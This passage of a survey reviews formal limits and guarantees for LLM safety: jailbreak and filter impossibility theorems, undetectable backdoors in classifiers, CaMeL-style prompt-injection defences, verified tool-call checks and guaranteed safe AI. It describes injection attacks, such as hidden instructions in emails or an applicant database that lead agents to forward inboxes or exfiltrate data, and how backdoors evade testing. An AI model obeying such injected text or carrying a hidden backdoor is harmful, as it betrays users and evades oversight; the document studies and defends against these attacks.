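| Weight $\alpha$ of the ill-behaved component | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One in a billion | 5 | 3 | 2 |
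| One in a trillion | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds at most about one and a half sentences to the prompt needed to elicit it. Other precautions also only lengthen the prompt. If there is a system prompt, the required length grows in proportion to its length. Generating $n$ replies and sending the best one adds $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences, or about 0.7 for a thousand replies at $\beta = 10$. In a conversation, the user has to write more in total because the model's own well-behaved replies counteract the user's text.

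The theorem assumes that the model has an ill-behaved component that the context can strengthen. A behaviour that is rare but possible isn't enough. If the phone company's chatbot insulted one customer in a million at random, whatever anyone typed, it would have no such component and the theorem wouldn't apply. The assumption is plausible for real language models, because they pick up tone and persona from context, but nobody can separate a real model into its components to check it.

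Wolf and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. In a test of agreeableness, the ordinary chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the prediction, and a system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times smaller before safety training, and so conjectured that training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. These results concern personality in a 2023 model, and a disagreeable reply is much easier to produce than correct instructions for a weapon.

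The theorem covers a model with fixed weights and no filter. It doesn't rule out distributional guarantees, because the prompts that bring out the behaviour may be extremely rare in ordinary use. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail. However, their formula gives a prompt length that is sufficient for an attack to succeed, and shorter prompts may also work, so a limit below that length doesn't prove safety.

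Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that a filter with a limited computing budget doesn't remove the remaining harm either. In their tests, the measured rate of harmful output fell as the budget grew, then levelled off above zero. But they used keywords to identify harmful output, so false alarms alone could explain why the rate stayed above zero. A proof that the rate is above zero also doesn't show whether it is one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

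### Judging what a text means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge meaning, such as a filter that blocks malicious programs. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. So no filter can correctly sort every program a chatbot might write into malicious and harmless.

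Rice's theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They therefore prove a second theorem for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user requests, and that an answer counts as forbidden if the user can recover a forbidden text from it. Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know what the user can recover from it must either allow everything or block everything.

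This standard is very strict because it forbids any text that could have a hidden meaning. The theorem doesn't cover filters that also read the user's request, or models that can't reliably follow every such instruction. It also sets no minimum on how many harmful answers a filter misses in practice, so a distributional guarantee remains possible.

### What "no general method" leaves open

Rice's theorem only rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for all programs, so it can still be possible to guarantee the behaviour of a particular program. The phone company's engineers, for example, need a proof about one refund program, and they can write that program so that the proof is easy. The theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know" but is always right when it returns "yes" or "no".

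In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that developers can build provably aligned models from a finite set of provably aligned operations. They conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture, and that developers should guarantee that the system always stops after finitely many steps.

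The obstacle to verifying a language model with fixed weights and a limit on prompt length is the amount of computation required, not undecidability. Someone could in principle check every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are about $10^{5176}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Exact verification of neural networks faces the same obstacle. Rice's theorem is more relevant to an agent that writes and runs its own programs with a very large memory.

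Some papers argue similarly from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that an AI system could be safe even though its safety cannot be proved within the chosen rules. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) also derives limits on AI security from Gödel's theorem. Neither conclusion implies that the safety of a particular system is unprovable, and a developer could choose to deploy only systems proved safe.

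### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A filter can classify every answer correctly and still let forbidden information out over several conversations. Suppose the phone company forbids its chatbot from revealing a customer's address. The filter passes a street name in one conversation and a house number in another, because neither is an address by itself. Glukhov and colleagues argue that this weakness affects any filter that checks answers separately. In the worst case, even a filter that allows only two different answers can let a forbidden text through over enough conversations.

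An attacker has to know how the parts fit together, which isn't always possible. Single letters, for example, don't help someone who doesn't already know what they should spell. A provider can also restrict the chatbot to approved questions and answers and check combinations of them, although there may be too many. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem and using access control to limit what untrusted users and inputs can affect.

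Limiting the number of conversations can also support a guarantee. If a chatbot can only choose among 16 prewritten answers, each answer carries at most four bits of information. Ten conversations with one answer each then carry at most 40 bits, about as much as five characters of plain text. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines a more general bound on the forbidden information an attacker can expect to gain over $k$ interactions, and proposes randomised responses to enforce it. The provider would still have to stop attackers from opening more accounts to get around the limit.

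### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no prompt filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a predictable amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

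The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem, which shows that fast filters fail on some model, not on every model. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outsider who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model's internals, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument for their recommendation to give regulators access to the weights, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee for one known model and its filter.

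The theorem leaves several kinds of guarantee possible. Erase-and-check's certificate still holds because it covers only requests that the filter already recognises, with a limited number of added tokens. A company can also accept only a short list of approved prompts, since the theorem applies only when the innocent prompts are varied. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal states, an approach explored in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), but nobody has proved that these filters catch every harmful prompt.

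The theorem also doesn't apply to filters about as powerful as the model. It usually requires a gap between $t$ steps for the model and $t^c$ for the filter, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If $c = 0.5$ and the model takes a trillion steps, the theorem rules out filters limited to about a million steps. It might not rule out a filter that is only 100 times faster than the model.

A second theorem covers filters that check answers. For every model, there is a second model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that the proof constructs the second model and the measure of harm together. The theorem therefore doesn't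 show that filters fail when the measure of harm is fixed in advance.

The theorem also applies only to harm that is hard to recognise from the text, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. If a program can recognise the harm, such as a refund above $50, that program can serve as the filter. Villa and colleagues also prove that if a model securely meets one requirement and a filter securely checks another, the combined system meets both. Developers still have to build a secure filter, which may need about as much computation as the model.

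In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every classification task learnable within certain limits has either an attack that beats all defenders with much less computing power or a defence that withstands all attackers with much less. "Much less" means roughly the square root, so a side with $10^{12}$ operations faces opponents with fewer than about $10^6$. A defence also counts as successful if it can tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones.

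For tasks with many valid answers, this either-or result can fail when the gap is slightly smaller. Under cryptographic assumptions, there is a task on which a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is stronger than any fixed model published in advance. The task is artificial, but the result gives some theoretical support for letting a model or filter spend more time on each prompt.

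### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

A company that buys its filter from a vendor also has to trust how the vendor trained it. A dishonest vendor could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the filter's decision by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a vendor can do this to any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. A tester who can only submit inputs can't efficiently find even one on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

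They prove a stronger result for two training methods, both much simpler than those behind current language models. For these methods, even a tester with the weights and the training data can't efficiently detect the backdoor.

Such backdoors would also limit what a verifier can certify. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers but allows a backdoor of the stronger kind. A vendor could then produce classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust ones, although a small change to any input can make them fail. A sound verifier cannot certify these backdoored classifiers. If it is also efficient, it cannot certify more than a tiny fraction of the robust ones either, because it would then be an efficient test that distinguishes the two.

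A customer can avoid this problem by checking the training itself. The vendor would have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers it couldn't manipulate. This takes considerably more computation than training alone and is difficult if the customer relies on the vendor to design the algorithm. The customer can't rely on training the model a little further instead, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive this.

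Randomized smoothing can neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The basic masking bound holds for any filter, including a backdoored one, so a certified radius of five tokens protects against a backdoor triggered by changing at most five tokens. But a vendor who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor triggered by larger changes.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger result to other training methods, provided the developer then obfuscates the network (scrambles its code without changing what it computes). The proof needs stronger cryptographic assumptions, and developers don't normally obfuscate weights like this. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers attackers whose backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When computing power is limited, defending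 against these attackers is easier than learning the function from examples, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) asks whether a user can remove a backdoor without looking for it. It starts with a program that adds numbers on a clock face but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with a new $u$ each time, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time, even if the program always gets $x+y$ wrong when asked directly. The method works because addition lets the user replace one fixed question with several random ones, and there is no obvious way to do this with a request to a chatbot.

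## Guarantees built into the system around the model

A company that can't rule out jailbreaks or backdoors in its model can still limit the effects of the model's output. The phone company's proven $50 limit on refunds is a simple example. Similar designs can limit the topics a chatbot writes about or the actions an agent takes. The model may still misbehave in any way the design doesn't cover.

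### A cap on off-topic answers

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that caps the probability that a chatbot gives any particular off-topic answer, whatever the user types. VALID adds a second, much smaller language model called the guide. The developer trains the guide only on text about the permitted topic, so it gives very low probabilities to other text. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so a jailbreak can't change the probability the guide gives to a piece of text.

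Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the main model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Let $G(y)$ be the guide's probability for the same text, and $N$ its length in tokens. The system draws a response from the main model and sends it only if

$$\frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le 2^{kN}$$

where the developer chooses $k$. Otherwise it draws another response, and after $T$ failed attempts it declines to answer. The probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the system sends $y$ then satisfies

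$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

This holds because one attempt returns $y$ with a probability of at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, and making $T$ attempts multiplies that probability by at most $T$. If $L(y \mid x)$ is above $2^{kN}G(y)$, the system always rejects $y$. If it is below, the system accepts $y$, but the main model produces $y$ with a probability of at most $2^{kN}G(y)$.

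Suppose the phone company sets $k = 3$ and $T = 1$, which allows the main model's probability to be up to eight times the guide's for each token. The guide gives a 20-token plan for tax fraud an average probability of 0.001 per token. No prompt can then make the system send that plan with a probability above $(8 \times 0.001)^{20}$, or about $10^{-42}$. If a normal answer about a phone bill averages 0.5 per token from the main model and 0.2 from the guide, the ratio is 2.5, which is below the limit of eight, so the answer passes.

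Emde and colleagues tested this on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions. The medical system combined Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. With a cap of one in 100,000 on every response in a set of off-topic answers, the system rejected 15% of genuine medical answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, they counted a question as solved only if the model chose the right option and the full correct answer also passed the check. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% at that cap and 47.7% at a cap of one in 10 billion.

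The cap applies to each response separately, but someone who wants a plan for tax fraud will accept many different wordings. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the caps over all off-topic responses, and the total would often be too large to be useful. In the phone company's example, the caps for all 20-token off-topic texts add up to $8^{20}$, about $10^{18}$, times the guide's chance of writing any off-topic text of that length. The total therefore limits the chatbot only if that chance is less than about one in $10^{18}$.

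The guide also makes mistakes because it doesn't see the prompt. It treats "Once a year" the same whether the question is about filing tax returns or showering, although it is a bad answer to the second. A small guide may also be unable to distinguish a safe dose of a drug from a dangerous one. The certificate restricts the subject of an answer but does little to ensure that the advice is sound. The impossibility proofs about weak filters don't rule out this design, because the guide rejects unfamiliar text without having to recognise harm.

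### Keeping an attacker's text out of the plan

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent may read, such as an email, file or web page. For example, a line in an email might tell the agent to forward the user's inbox. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents such text from adding steps to the agent's plan. It builds on a two-model design by the programmer Simon Willison. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL with an email task similar to the following one.

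An employee of the phone company asks an assistant to find a supplier's address in the latest email and send the supplier the new price list. A planning model, which receives only this request, writes a short program:

```
message = latest_email()
address = reader("Find the supplier's address", message)
send_email(to=address, attach="price list")
```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The `reader` in the second line is another language model, which has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the reader may try to obey, but it can't forward anything. The planning model never reads the email, and its program has no step that forwards the inbox.

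The attacker can still trick the reader into returning the attacker's address instead of the supplier's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. The address came from an email, so its label is "untrusted", and a rule can forbid sending price lists to untrusted addresses. The software then stops at the third line or asks the employee to approve the address.

The design protects in two ways, neither of which depends on a model recognising the attack. The fixed program determines which actions are possible, and the rules on labelled values, known as information-flow control, determine what data those actions may use.

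### How many tasks the agent can still do

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, plus a set of prompt injections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Rates were lower in later tests. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In an adapted test in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 tasks.

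Some failures had nothing to do with security. In 22 of the 97 tasks in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, the software allowed the plan to run, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably fix many of these.

The rules on data by themselves greatly reduce how often CaMeL completes its tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on the banking tasks with these rules on and off. It completed 67% of runs with one model and 71% with another when the rules were off, but only 37.5% with each model when they were on.

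A strict rule makes some ordinary requests impossible. If a user asks an agent to find a friend's bank details on the friend's website and send $50, untrusted data has to reach the payment tool. The software could ask the user to approve each such payment, but Willison warns that people who get many approval requests start to approve them without thinking. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a group of 11 researchers openly accepts this limitation, and that their designs deliberately stop agents from taking on arbitrary tasks.

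The fixed program seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without data rules on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Gaps in the design and later repairs

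CaMeL's guarantee depends on its software tracking labels correctly, which nobody had proved. Garby and colleagues found a way for secrets to leak. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes", change it to "no" if a customer's balance is low, and send an email if it is still "yes". Sending the email reveals that the balance is not low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when an assignment that depends on a secret runs, so the unchanged "yes" still counts as public. An attacker can't write the program directly, so exploiting this leak would require a program that happens to contain such a pattern.

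Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved its information-flow guarantee in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. The theorem is a form of noninterference. Roughly, if an attacker changes the untrusted inputs, the probabilities of the trusted results stay the same. The inputs may still affect whether the program finishes, and they can affect trusted results if the program explicitly "endorses" an untrusted value, which means treating it as trusted from then on.

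With enforcement always on, the agent completed 75% of the banking runs using GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the agent was asked to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required. Without endorsement, the system blocked this attack, but the two models tested that way completed fewer tasks.

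The near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never contain. The benchmark's attacks also mostly fail against some recent models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but they warn that stronger attacks might.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, and a coordinating agent passed a summary to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the summary as part of its user's request, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

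Their repair gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the software keeps data from tools out of the instruction input. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the repair. On the maintenance tasks, the repair lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

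Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the plan must cover whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program before seeing the screen. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

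An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a step for closing such notices. The agent ends up on the attacker's website even though it followed its plan exactly. Rules on data are hard to apply here because a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

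### Proved checks on tool calls

A company can also check each of the agent's actions just before it happens, without restricting how the agent plans. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a program compares every tool call with rules written in Lean. The rules can refer to the company's database and to earlier events. For example, a rule for exchanges might require that the order belongs to the customer and that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. If the program can't find the facts it needs, it denies the call.

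Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, every call the program allows satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. The guarantee depends on the program receiving accurate facts and on no call bypassing it.

The test used five small and medium-sized Qwen models in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Without the check, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of about 1,390 conversations, and with it they made none. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the check and 70.9% when the program explained each denial, a difference small enough to be chance. When the program denied calls without explanation, they completed 68.9%.

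Protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed much more in a second benchmark, which included deliberate attacks. That share fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of attacks in the user's own request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The researchers had allowed agents to read data but not change it, and many tasks required changes. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, the share of ordinary tasks completed stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

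Some rules concern a whole series of actions. A company may require an agent to resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens, and no check on a single call can ensure that the agent will do so later. Nikolaou and colleagues check the entire plan before the agent acts. Their software explores every route through the plan and, if one breaks a rule, returns that route so the planner can correct the plan. In a small test, with rules the researchers chose to show what CaMeL can't express, the software caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

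*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs about plans with a check on each call. When the software blocks an action, the plan gives the agent another route. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Each task cost about $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without any protection.

The verified agent did not always complete more tasks than the unprotected one. On a set of long computer tasks, it completed 18.6%, all without breaking the rules. The unprotected agent completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation. Which agent is more useful depends on how much harm the violations would do.

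### Rules that people have to get right

He and colleagues report no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. This follows almost automatically from the design, because the software blocks what the rules forbid and the test counts breaches of the same rules. The researchers' review of their results is more informative, because they found incorrect and missing rules even though they had already checked the rules by hand.

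Sankar and colleagues' results also suggest that the formal rules leave gaps. A language model acting as judge compared the agents' actions with the original plain-English policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the check and 6.5% with the check and explanations. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that nobody had put into Lean. In some cases the program had received a false record of the customer's agreement, because another model produced those records from the conversation and the proof doesn't cover that step.

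Developers can use proofs to look for errors in the rules themselves. Suppose the phone company limits each refund to $50 but forgets to limit the number of refunds. An agent could then refund $50 twice on a $60 order without breaking a rule. The company would notice the gap if it tried to prove that total refunds never exceed the price of the order.

*Tether* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of proof. The user states a requirement that must always hold, and a language model either writes a proof or looks for a sequence of actions that violates it. Lean checks the result, so a faulty proof doesn't pass. The proof covers action sequences of any length because it shows that each permitted action preserves the requirement.

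Someone still has to identify the requirements that the system enforces. Even perfect rules may allow an action that causes harm outside the software, and ruling out such actions would require a model of the world.

### Certificates attached to an output

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes attaching a machine-checked proof to individual outputs, covering the calculations around the language model. For example, software can split a medical recommendation into separate claims, and a second model can label each claim as supported or contradicted by the documents the system retrieved. A Lean proof shows that the software added up the labels correctly and that it blocks the recommendation if contradicted claims carry too much weight.

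This would catch a recommendation in which 95% of the claims have support but one, about the patient's kidney function, conflicts with the drug's label. The proof shows that the output meets a written specification, given the second model's labels, but not that the recommendation is medically right. If that model mislabels a claim or the retrieved document is wrong, the certificate can be valid even though the recommendation is false. Koomullil's system lists such assumptions by name so that a user can inspect and reject them.

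In a test with questions based on Wikipedia, the check caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity caught them all only when it wrongly blocked at least 26.6% of answers. Koomullil revised the test's hypotheses before the final run, so the test needs to be repeated independently.

A similar certificate for agents' actions blocked 67% of unsafe file operations, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands. Both fell short of the 95% target Koomullil had set. The proofs were valid, but the written conditions didn't cover some of the dangerous operations.

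### Harm made of text alone

Rules on actions can't stop an agent from giving dangerous advice. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with the check and 41.0% without it. In medical tasks, five kinds of attack, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, succeeded 21% to 37% of the time.

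CaMeL has the same limitation. Tallam and Miller point out that it doesn't inspect the agent's final response to the user. If an attacker's document contains a false instruction to send a file to an outside address, the agent may include it in a summary and the user may carry it out.

Domain certification applies to text, but it only limits off-topic answers, so it doesn't rule out a wrong diagnosis from a medical chatbot. A company can sometimes screen for harmful text with a rule that a program can check, such as allowing only approved replies about drug doses. For open-ended advice, it still has to rely on a filter, and it can usually guarantee only the filter's error rate on data like the data used to calibrate it.

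## Proposals to prove safety against a model of the world

The phone company can prove that its refund program never pays more than $50, but that proof doesn't cover what happens after the money arrives. A guarantee about effects outside the software requires a mathematical description of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others propose building AI systems around such descriptions, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI.

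### The three parts and their levels

A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect the outside world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI's plan or program against both and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can put a probability on some events, such as a component failure. When they can't defend any single probability, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, the model can give a range, and the verifier has to use the worst value in it.

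Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. The right-hand column applies their levels to a power grid.

| Level | World model | On a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None stated; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and code | A controller trained on past operating records |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the grid's frequency |
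| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models they already have | The system must give enough weight to the textbook equations |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Engineers approve every equation and failure rate |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | The equations come with proven limits on their error |
| 5 | None needed, because the guarantee covers every possible world | A command never exceeds a set size, whatever the grid does |

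Verified rules for an agent's tools, such as the refund limit, resemble level 5, which can be achieved only for properties that don't depend on how the world responds.

Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. The levels in between cover rules learned from human judgements and formal rules that people write or audit. The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10, starting with no quantitative guarantee and moving through increasingly systematic testing to sound bounds and formal proofs. A system can score high on one scale and low on another. For example, a proof may be perfect but rely on a simulator that people cannot read, in which case its guarantee still depends on the simulator's accuracy.

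### A small power grid

Suppose an AI controls a battery that keeps a small grid close to its normal frequency of 50 hertz. Let $x_t$ be the deviation from 50 hertz in minute $t$, $u_t$ the battery's correction and $w_t$ the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. A very simple world model is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1$$

The specification requires that the deviation never exceed 0.5 hertz. To enforce it, a monitor accepts the AI's command only if $|x_t + u_t| \le 0.1$. Otherwise a backup controller takes over and sets $u_t = -x_t$.

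If the deviation is at most 0.2 hertz now, the accepted correction brings it to 0.1 or less, and the next disturbance adds at most 0.1. So the deviation is still at most 0.2 a minute later, and the same argument applies to every later minute. The proof assumes that the battery can correct 0.2 hertz in one minute, but it holds for any AI, even a jailbroken language model. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes the same combination of main controller, monitor and backup.

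On a real grid, the equations are too complicated for such a short argument. Engineers can instead look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles stored energy and falls as the system settles. If it falls from every permitted state, the system is stable. Such a function can be very hard to find but is much easier to check. Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as these functions, then checking them with a small trusted program.

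The proof also needs a limit on the disturbances, and the limit might not hold. If a larger disturbance occurs with probability at most $q$ in any minute, the chance of at least one in a year is at most $525{,}600\,q$. This bound is about 0.05% if $q$ is one in a billion and 53% if $q$ is one in a million. By the rule of three, a year of records without a larger disturbance shows only that $q$ is below about six in a million. The engineers need physical knowledge of the grid to justify a smaller figure.

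### Bengio's cautious predictor

Bengio suggests a way to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which world model is right. A predictor considers many theories of the world, updates their probabilities as data arrive, and blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too much harm. Bengio and colleagues proved bounds of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024).

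Suppose the predictor gave the true theory a probability of at least $\pi$ before it saw any data. The data may mislead it for a while, but under the true theory, data that strongly favour a wrong theory are correspondingly rare. On average, the reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises above its starting value, which is at most $1/\pi$. The chance that it ever reaches $1/(\delta\pi)$ is then at most $\delta$, by the same mathematics as the betting monitor for error rates. So, with confidence $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability always stays above $\delta\pi$, and

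$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm} \mid a) \;\le\; \max_{\tau:\, P(\tau \mid D) \ge \delta\pi} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau)$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $D$ the data and $\tau$ a theory. For example, the battery's AI might propose an unusual command, about which three theories disagree:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 1% |
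| C | 0.01 | 50% |

The average prediction is about 0.7%, so a rule that permits up to 2% would let the command through. But with $\pi = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, every theory with a probability of at least 0.005 counts. Theory C meets that threshold, so the bound is 50% and the predictor blocks the command. If later data lower C's probability below 0.005, the bound falls to 1% and the command passes.

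The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list. A longer list makes that less likely, but it also spreads the starting probability more thinly. If $\pi$ is one in a trillion, the cutoff is so low that the predictor has to account for very unlikely theories that predict disaster, and it may block almost everything until it has a lot of data. The proof also assumes that the predictor calculates the probabilities exactly. A neural network would only approximate them, so the proof would also need a bound on the network's errors.

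In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on a predictor of this type, called Scientist AI. Under the plan that Bengio and colleagues published that year, the system would explain the world and answer questions but pursue no goals. It could also serve as a guardrail, estimating how likely another AI's action is to cause harm. The plan is a research agenda and doesn't provide a harm bound for any existing language model.

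### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build the tools for guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to Ammann, its aims in 2024 were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

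By April 2025, nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for applications, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports. That June, ARIA offered £18 million for a single team to develop the machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

ARIA cancelled that competition before it chose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, says the plan also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI, so it has largely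 given up its original political aim.

The tools are meant to include languages for describing systems that combine software, physics and neural networks, a proof database that many AI agents can use at once, and ways for people to review specifications. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a verified product. A red team then attacks the products with AI tools.

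Dalrymple's preferred test case in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military programme, is a good precedent. Testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood them.

One of the newly funded projects, Keystone, concerns language models directly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone's goal as machine-checked guarantees for the software that runs models for many customers on shared hardware. Such guarantees could rule out one customer's data reaching another, but they wouldn't limit what the model writes.

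The results so far are mostly foundations. Ammann's May 2026 plan describes what the tools and applications should achieve but reports no finished demonstration. Part of the applications budget was still unallocated then. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made some of the boldest claims for this approach in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. They argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety.

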